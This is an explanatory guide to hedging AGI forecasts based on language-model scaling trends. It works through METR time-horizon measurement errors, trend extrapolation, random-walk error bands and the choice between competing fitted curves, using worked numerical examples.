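# How to hedge AGI forecasts based on language model scaling

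## What an AGI forecast based on scaling consists of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. Forecasters set that bar in different places, so a forecast date means little unless the milestone is stated too. They also use different methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on computing power, extrapolated trends and scenarios. Forecasts based on scaling start from the observation that language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have improved fairly steadily as developers put more computing power into them. The forecaster measures this improvement, extends the trend forward and finds the date when it reaches a level chosen to represent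 AGI.

Hedging an AGI forecast based on scaling means spreading its probability over a wider range of dates the less the forecaster knows. This requires some understanding of how the forecast works and where it is uncertain.

### The quantities that forecasters extend

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI model. Developers train a language model by showing it text and adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts the text better. More compute lets them use more parameters and more text. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year. Each tenfold increase has brought a steady gain on many tests, and researchers call a measured regularity like this a scaling law. A scaling law relates performance to compute,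 data or size but not to time, so a forecaster can derive a date only by adding an assumption about how fast those inputs will grow.

Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. 80,000 Hours put this gain at tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. If training compute grows fourfold in the same year, then "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows twelvefold. Measuring how much compute a better algorithm saves requires deciding what counts as equal performance, so effective compute always depends on some test of ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave this as one reason for switching its main display in August 2026 to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

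The most widely used single measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

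The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they finish at all. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon is also much shorter when the required success rate is higher. In September 2026 the best models had horizons above 16 hours at 50% but, by 80,000 Hours' figures, only about three hours at 80%.

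The time horizon became famous because it grew at a regular rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 METR paper that introduced it, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) confirmed the acceleration, reporting a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update, with the best models completing tasks that take a person about a working week.

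### Four steps from a score to a date

To make a scaling forecast, a forecaster measures an ability, extends its trend, chooses a threshold and attaches probabilities to dates. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project released a model small enough to work through by hand. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, which falls short of AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers.

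Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put present uplift at 2x. He arrived at this by weighing evidence that disagreed: a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x and probably erred on the low side, a staff survey at Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) that averaged 4x, and a colleague's private estimate of 1.7x for research work in general. For the trend, he assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1x means no help at all, so only the excess over one measures what AI adds. For the threshold he took 20x. The waiting time is then

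months to threshold = doubling time × log₂[(threshold − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

which comes to 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that lands in May 2028.

So far the forecast is one date with no probability attached. The remaining step is to replace each number with a range, compute the date for many combinations, and look at how the dates spread. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the typical value in the group's fuller model, delays the date by less than four months. Setting present uplift to 1.04x, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, delays it by nearly two years, to the spring of 2030. In this model, disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today affects the date far more than disagreement about the threshold.

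### Where the date can go wrong

The first step is measurement, because its errors carry into every later step. METR (2026) put the historical error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models, which succeed at most of its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's statistical model produces intervals this wide when few tasks are long enough to separate one strong model from another. The update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks, but the times humans need for these tasks are also estimates.

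The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. METR fits an exponential, which doubles at a constant pace, because it has seen no slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and METR warns that when an S-curve is fitted to its early part alone, small differences in the data can lead to wildly different ceilings.

A curve that fits past data can also fail when the causes of the trend change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that several measures of ability sped up around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, which were trained to work through problems step by step. Extending the seven-month doubling from the start of 2024 would have predicted elevenfold growth in time horizons over two years, whereas a four-month doubling gives 64-fold growth.

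Even if we forecast the measure perfectly, it may not have much to do with AGI. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Using the same method, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI tests for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's data on its own internal work and finds the extrapolations 33 times too long at 80% success. Definitions of AGI also differ enough to move a forecast by years.

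The last source of error is whatever the model omits, such as a shortage of training data, a war over Taiwan, a new law, or a mistake in the code. No parameter covers this error, so Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures forecasters, adjusts for it by hand. An earlier AI Futures model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. Lifland distrusted the model enough to set his own median at 2030, and in August 2026 he judged that the later date still looked more accurate. That month he again set his forecast later than the model's, but by less, because the new model had been tested more.

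### Hedging, vagueness and insurance

Hedging a forecast means stating its uncertainty as probabilities. "A 25% chance of AGI by 2029, 50% by 2033" leaves the date open but commits the forecaster to numbers that others can score, use in a calculation or bet against. This is close to the opposite of everyday hedging, which softens a claim until nobody can hold the speaker to it. For example, "AGI could come sooner than many people think" conveys almost nothing because it is compatible with every possible future.

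Eli Lifland helped write AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. A forecaster can ease this trade-off by defining the milestone exactly and spreading probability over a wide range of dates. The milestone has to be exact, and much of Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's loosely worded prediction of "powerful AI" in terms that events could confirm or refute.

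Insurance is a separate matter because it concerns action. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without waiting for agreement on how probable they are. A government might reasonably spend money preparing for a 5% chance of AGI by 2028 if being unprepared would be bad enough, but that is no reason to raise the forecast to 30%. If a forecaster moves the date earlier "to be safe", the same caution gets counted twice, because the planner who reads the forecast will add a safety margin too.

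### Trend extrapolation and causal models

Suppose someone asks when a model will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. In September 2026, models could complete three-hour tasks at that rate. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so task length would have to double 5.8 times.

Trend extrapolation extends the past pattern without modelling what produced it. At one doubling every four months, 5.8 doublings take about 23 months, so the extrapolated date is August 2028. 80,000 Hours also arrives at 2028.

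A causal model forecasts progress by projecting each of the inputs that drive it. Part of the speed-up after 2024 came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Reinforcement learning grew from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to most of it by late 2026. While that share was rising, developers could increase reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute, but this extra growth has to end because the share cannot exceed 100%. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised estimates, argued that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time went straight back to seven months, the same 5.8 doublings would take until early 2030.

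The two methods start from the same score but give dates about a year and a half apart. The causal argument is sensible, but it assumes that the rising share was the main cause of the speed-up and that nothing will take its place. 80,000 Hours observe that a new driver of progress has turned up every year or two, and METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. Causal models also don't always give later dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons from inputs too, and concludes that AI systems are now speeding up the researchers who build their successors, so simply extending the old trend would give too late a date. A causal model can explain why the trend might change, but it relies on more assumptions that could be wrong.

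### Medians, intervals and the long right tail

Forecasters usually summarise a distribution by its median, the value with equal probability on either side, and by a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the model. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours, which made that range her 60% interval. The 60% depended on her model being right, and by early March she thought the forecast much too conservative.

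Her interval runs from 15 to 40 hours, which is nine hours below her median of 24 and sixteen above it. The ratios are almost equal, since 24 is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is about 1.7 times 24, as one would expect for a quantity that grows by doubling.

Distributions over arrival dates are skewed to the right for a related reason. The waiting time is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time, and people tend to be unsure of the doubling time by a factor. Take the Automated Coder again, which is 4.25 doublings away. With the central doubling time of five months, the wait is 21 months. Halving the doubling time cuts the wait to 11 months, which is ten months sooner, while doubling it extends the wait to 42 months, which is 21 months later. The distribution also can't start before the present, but it can extend for centuries, and some of the probability may belong to "never".

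Slowing growth in compute and the research workforce further lengthens the tail of late arrival dates. One of the AI Futures Project forecasters, answering a reader, explained that both inputs grow more slowly the further one projects, so later arrival dates go with slower growth. 80,000 Hours expects limits on chip production and investment to take hold around 2030. If AI has not reached the threshold by then, progress towards it will be slower, and a modest shortfall in ability can mean a delay of many years.

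The skew also separates the median from the mode, the single most likely date. The AI 2027 scenario caused much confusion on this point. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes it as a modal forecast, and Kokotajlo has said that his median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was the early 2030s. A commenter on *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out that writing a scenario by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next gives a total that is too short, even as a mode. If each of five stages most likely takes six months but averages ten, because a few take much longer, adding up the most likely durations gives 30 months, while the actual total centres nearer to 50.

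### Three forecasts from 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Because these dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and the unconditional median falls some years later.

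In October 2026, 80,000 Hours put the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. It defined AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and based its estimate largely on extending trends and asking how long the forces driving them can last.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, gave by far the shortest timeline of the three. The group forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive model run, there was under a 4% chance that progress would be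 as fast by November as they now believed it was. The biggest reason they changed their minds was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's central estimate was that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

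## How errors in measurement and trend become errors in the date

METR fits its success curve to several attempts by each AI at about 230 tasks. With t as the time that a skilled person needs for a task, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

The number h is the 50% time horizon, and the slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula implies that the odds of success on a task of length t, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h ÷ t)^β. The odds are therefore one to one when a task is as long as the horizon. METR's software chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to a task that has many closely related tasks in the suite. The same two numbers determine the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

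In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6. This curve is shallow enough that Opus 4.6 would still have a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, twice its 50% horizon. It also means that small errors in the success rate become large errors in the horizon. If the true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% and the slope stayed the same, the 50% horizon would be nearly 17 hours.

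### Errors in a single horizon

In a March 2026 note, METR judged the choice of tasks to be the most important source of error. The suite's tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours, so only a few fall at any given length, and those few may happen to suit one AI better than another. To estimate this error, METR repeatedly draws a new suite at random from the old one, with some tasks repeated and others missing, and refits the curve each time. This procedure gives the usual error of a factor of two in each direction. The interval Cotra quotes for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, extends much further above the estimate than below it.

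A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of its suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt after Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop is just noise from relying on so few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that success on the longest tasks, "by luck or overfitting", could raise a model's horizon.

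The shape of the success curve also matters, because it can make failures on very easy tasks lengthen a model's 50% horizon. METR's curve allows almost no failures on these tasks, but language models do sometimes fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, and for recent models the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Flattening may also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to rise in lockstep, have recently diverged, as a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out.

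METR also found that a term in its fitting procedure made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The human completion times are also uncertain. METR takes the geometric mean of people's successful attempts at a task. Where it has no usable attempts, someone estimates the time. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Some of this noise averages out, but not among the longest tasks. Suppose twenty tasks all really take eight hours. Random errors will put some of them at three hours and some at twenty, and the ones at twenty will then be among the longest in the suite. A strong model that passes them will be credited with twenty-hour work, even though the tasks really take eight.

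Because the noise can't be removed, METR estimated the horizon without it by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating backwards. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the measured horizon. METR puts little weight on this figure because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. It could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

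An error that changes all the human times by the same factor is easier to deal with, because it leaves the ratios between horizons unchanged, and the doubling time depends only on those ratios. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR says that its human times are probably too long, since the people it pays know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day, and it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire. If this bias lengthens the times for short and long tasks by the same factor, it doesn't affect the doubling time.

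It would not survive an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler names one that the public data cannot settle: METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Their times would then understate how long the hard tasks take an ordinary professional, and the measured trend would be too slow. The noise at the top of the scale has the opposite effect. METR found that it made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so any inflation falls on the newest points, which are the ones a forecaster looks at to decide whether progress has sped up. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. Going from 5 hours to 12 in that time means a doubling time of two months. Going from 5 hours to METR's noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes means a doubling time of about four. (Opus 4.5 would need some adjustment as well, which would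 bring the two figures closer.)

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same improvement in ability. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimates the relationship from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and its model predicts held-out results better than METR's. Between about 2 and 30 minutes the relationship is almost flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. An AI whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, so some of the progress that followed it was smaller than it looks on the chart. Nguyen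 and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Above 30 minutes they find the relationship close to METR's assumption again, which is reassuring for recent models, but the data end at 30 hours and nobody knows whether the relationship flattens or steepens beyond that.

### Whether METR can still measure the best models

METR could not reliably measure the longest time horizons with the task suite it used until the autumn of 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged that suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change lowered the upper bound on Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above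 16 hours were unreliable.

METR can again measure the strongest models using the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November. But these measurements rely on estimated human times, so they depend more on judgement than those for the models of 2024 did. Timing even one person on such a task would mean paying a professional for weeks, and some professionals would give up. The update's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

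### From hours to months

The date formula for time horizons works like the one for coding uplift:

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

If the present horizon is Opus 4.6's 12 hours and the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, the threshold is 13.9 times the horizon, or 3.8 doublings away. A more distant threshold would be a project that takes one person 125 working years, or a team of 25 five years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 250,000 hours, or 14.35 doublings from 12 hours.

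*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 135 days, or 4.4 months, for 2025. With a range of 3.7 to 5.1 months around that estimate, the month-long task is 14 to 19 months away and the 125-year project is 53 to 73 months away. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month-long task arrives between April and September 2027. METR's November figures are a horizon of one 40-hour working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Starting from these instead, the month-long task is two doublings away and arrives in the summer of 2027, within the same range.

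If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, either date moves by one doubling time, or four to five months. That is about a quarter of the wait for the month-long task, but it hardly matters for the 125-year project, where the difference between doubling times of 3.7 and 5.1 months adds up to 20 months. The two kinds of error matter about equally for tasks of roughly half a working year, which are six doublings away. Measurement error is therefore the main concern for nearer thresholds, with error in the trend becoming more important as the threshold gets further away.

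The same conversion works for the other errors. Each row below takes a doubling time of 4.4 months.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | factor of 2 either way | 4.4 months either way | METR |
| Choice of success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.7 months later | METR |
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3.2 months later | METR |
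| Noise in human times (strongest models) | about 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | 2.3 months later, possibly 0–5.8 | METR |
| Error shared by all human times | factor of 2.3 either way | 5.3 months either way | ErnestScribbler |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.6–2.4 months earlier | ErnestScribbler |

Adding these errors up would be a mistake because they overlap. For instance, the error from using public tasks is partly an error from task choice, and METR found that the different success curves gave much more similar answers after it corrected for noise in the human times. METR's corrections mostly make the forecast date later, while counting people's failures makes it earlier. The factor of two from task choice is a fair allowance for a model in the middle of the scale, but for a model near the top, the true horizon could be more than twice the estimate. If Opus 4.6's true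 horizon had been 66 hours, the month-long task would have been five to seven months away.

Two choices of definition, the success rate and the length of a month, can shift the forecast date more than most of the errors in the table. Going from an 80% horizon of 70 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.2 doublings instead of 3.8, which adds 12 to 17 months. Some sources may also define a "month-long" task by the roughly 730 clock hours in a calendar month, where others mean 167 hours of work, and this adds 2.1 doublings, or 8 to 11 months. Anyone comparing two forecasts should check both definitions before concluding that the forecasters disagree about AI.

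### Why trend errors accumulate

The range of 3.7 to 5.1 months was a guess about how steady the trend is. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show how to derive a range from past data. They studied the cost of technologies such as transistors and solar panels, many of which get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. In their model, the natural logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by a constant amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock n:

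y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n(this year)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The more common method, drawing a straight line through the logarithms, assumes that every departure from the line is temporary. If a chip shortage sets AI developers back half a year, the straight-line forecast puts them back on the old line the next year. In the random walk, next year's progress starts from wherever this year's ended, so they remain half a year behind until a favorable shock makes up the loss. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk also forecast better, especially over short periods.

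Because shocks persist, the forecast gets worse further ahead even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. If yearly shocks are independent and each has standard deviation K (the volatility), their sum after τ years has a variance of τ × K². The typical error therefore grows only with the square root of time, because the shocks partly cancel.

In practice the forecaster doesn't know the drift and has to average it from m past yearly changes. That average has a variance of K²/m. The forecast then repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years the mistake is τ times as large and its variance is τ² × K²/m. Adding the two parts gives a total variance of K² × A, where

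A = τ + τ²/m

When the drift is estimated from six yearly changes, new shocks account for most of the forecast error up to six years ahead, and error in the estimated drift accounts for most of it after that. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes, which makes large errors more likely than under a normal distribution, so the appropriate distribution is Student's t with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With six changes, a 90% range extends 2.02 standard errors to either side, compared with 1.64 for the normal.

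The average of the yearly changes equals the last observation minus the first, divided by m, so a mistake in the latest time horizon enters the forecast twice, through the starting level and through the drift. If the latest horizon is twice too long and the forecaster estimates the drift from six years of changes, a forecast three years ahead comes out 2.8 times too long. The rule that a factor-of-two error shifts the date by one doubling time holds only if the doubling time is estimated independently of the latest horizon. The random walk also treats a measurement error as a permanent shock, even though the next, better measurement will undo it.

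### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from past data only and then compared with what followed. They used six years of a technology's costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. To find out how large the errors should be, they ran the same procedure on artificial cost histories generated from the model.

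The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but squared errors in the real data were about twice what the simple random walk allows, and Farmer and Lafond rejected that version. Real technologies have runs of good and bad years, so a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each shock carry over, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every distance, and the distribution fitted Student's t. They picked 63% because it matched, and the individual histories suggest a figure nearer 25%, so this is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would have been. The fit is still some evidence, because one adjustable number would not necessarily fit errors at twenty different distances.

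They also found that more history gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes they could test properly. Over the longest forecast periods, actual progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, but for forecasts of up to 11 years this could easily be chance.

### How wide a range this gives for time horizons

Suppose time horizons grow by 1.93 a year in natural logarithms. That is nearly sevenfold, or a doubling every 4.3 months. A forecaster with six yearly changes looks three years ahead, so A is 3 + 9/6, or 4.5. What remains is the volatility. Among the 53 technologies, the faster ones were also more erratic, and Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the relationship: volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate of improvement. For 1.93 this gives 1.49. The 90% range is then

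± 2.02 × √4.5 × 1.49 = ± 6.4 log units

Dividing this by 1.93 gives 3.3 years of trend in either direction. Three years of trend would take a 12-hour horizon to about 3,900 hours, close to two working years. The 90% range around that runs from under 7 hours to more than two million, so it includes the possibility that AI gets slightly worse over three years. Letting shocks carry over from year to year would widen the range by roughly a quarter.

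This range is doubtful because it depends on an extrapolated volatility. The growth rate of 1.93 a year is far above any in Farmer and Lafond's sample, where the fastest technologies were DNA sequencing at 0.84 and hard disks at 0.58. They also fitted a second curve, using the logarithms of growth rate and volatility, and the two curves fit the sample about equally well. At a growth rate of 1.93, the second curve gives a volatility of only 0.81.

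METR's own data suggest a still lower figure. ryan_greenblatt gave doubling times of around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's November 2026 update gives about 3.6 months. In natural logarithms, these are yearly growth rates of 1.2, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

| Where the volatility comes from | Volatility | 90% range three years ahead | In years of trend |
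|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond's straight line | 1.49 | ± 6.4 log units | ± 3.3 |
| Farmer and Lafond's second curve | 0.81 | ± 3.5 log units | ± 1.8 |
| Growth rates from METR's data | 0.5 | ± 2.1 log units | ± 1.1 |

The estimate of 0.5 is probably too low. It comes from four numbers, one of them an average over several years, and fitting one growth rate to a whole period smooths out the shocks within it. But a volatility of 1.49 would mean that horizons shrink in about one year out of ten, and the best measured horizon has not shrunk since 2019. For a forecast three years ahead, a range of one to two years either side seems defensible on this evidence.

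That range still assumes that the drift is constant, which is doubtful because each of the four growth rates is higher than the one before. A forecaster who uses all the history gets a drift of about 1.2, and one who uses only the recent past gets 1.9 or more. At the lower rate, three years of progress on the faster trend takes nearly five. The worked example combined the recent growth rate with the six years of evidence behind the slower one. With only two years of data for the drift, A rises from 4.5 to 7.5 and the range widens by about 30%. That increase doesn't account for how poorly two observations estimate the volatility. Whether to include the acceleration in the forecast at all depends on which curve one fits to the data.

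Converting log units to years at the average growth rate also hides the longer tail on the late side. With a volatility of 0.5, the error in the drift alone could plausibly put growth anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3 log units a year. A milestone three years away on the central trend would come half a year sooner at the fast end of that range and 0.8 years later at the slow end.

### The technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out

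Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, because they were interested in technologies that improve. This is a problem even for forecasts of AI, which is plainly improving, because they tested each technology's whole history, while a forecaster knows only that a technology has improved so far.

Suppose a technology's cost falls by 10% a year for eight years and then stays level for sixteen. If its yearly shocks are as large as those of solar panels, its average improvement over the 24 years will probably not be statistically significant, so it will be dropped from the sample. Yet a forecaster who extended the trend from the eighth year would have been wrong by a factor of about five by year 24. AGI forecasters most need to know how often such failures occur, and the selection rule tends to remove them.

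Several of the 13 look more like commodities that never had a trend, such as crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. Nuclear power is more worrying, because its cost rose. The published table gives only the average over each full history, so we can't tell from it whether a technology stalled or never got going. The 13 make up a fifth of the original sample, but the share that stalled after a promising start could be anywhere below that.

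Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on which technologies they included. They removed about half at random, 10,000 times, and the errors grew in the same way each time. But every half came from the 53 technologies that had already passed the test, so the check could not show the effect of excluding those that failed. The 53 also did not face every kind of disruption. About 39 of them are chemicals and metals, and the chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the first oil shock in 1973. Farmer and Lafond mention one trend outside the sample that broke, the cost of building coal power plants, which fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980.

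Some of the 53 technologies' trends did break, and the results include the errors from those breaks. A technology that improved for twenty years and then stalled for five would usually have been included in the sample. The sample is biased against early and lasting stalls, which matters for AI because most of the trends that forecasters extend are less than ten years old, so a stall now would be an early one.

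A straightforward way to correct for this selection is to return to all 66 technologies and, at each forecast date, include those that had shown significant improvement up to that date, whatever happened to them afterwards. If the errors were much the same, the selection would not have mattered. If they were larger, and mostly on the side of slower progress, the random walk's ranges would need a longer tail towards late dates. Without that test, the range of one to two years either side assumes a trend that continues after ordinary shocks, so a forecaster has to allow for a lasting stall separately.

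## Why past data fit several curves with different futures

Several kinds of curve fit METR's measurements about equally well, including an exponential, curves that grow faster than an exponential, and curves that level off. They diverge only after the data end, so a forecaster can't choose between them by how well they fit. The choice can change the forecast date of a distant threshold by years, and a curve that levels off may never reach it.

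### Four curves through the same points

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of results up to GPT-5.2, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Raw exam marks are a poor measure of ability because they depend on which questions happened to be on the paper. An item response model therefore estimates the students and the questions together. Each student gets an ability score. Each question gets a difficulty and a second number, a, for how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Here the AIs are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

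chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

METR first estimates a horizon for each AI and then draws a trend through the horizons. The reanalysis does both at once. It assumes that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, with random variation because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. It also assumes that ability follows some smooth curve over release dates. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow that range. This gives a probability distribution for every quantity in the model, including the date when an AI reaches a given horizon.

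The author tried four curves for ability. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, since difficulty rises with the logarithm of time. A quadratic accelerates. A power law can either accelerate or slow down, and in this case it came out accelerating. The saturating curve is an S-curve with a ceiling. These are the dates at which each one reaches two thresholds at 50% success:

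| Curve for ability | Month-long tasks: mean (95% interval) | 125-year tasks: mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
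| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The author compared the curves by estimating how well each would predict results left out of the fitting, but the scores were too close to favour any of them. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from its starting value, so the data contained almost no information about it.

Each interval in the table is a 95% interval only if its curve is the right one. The quadratic's mean date for 125-year tasks falls 18 months before the linear curve's interval begins. Even with the right curve, the intervals are too narrow, as the author points out, because the model treats the human completion times as exact.

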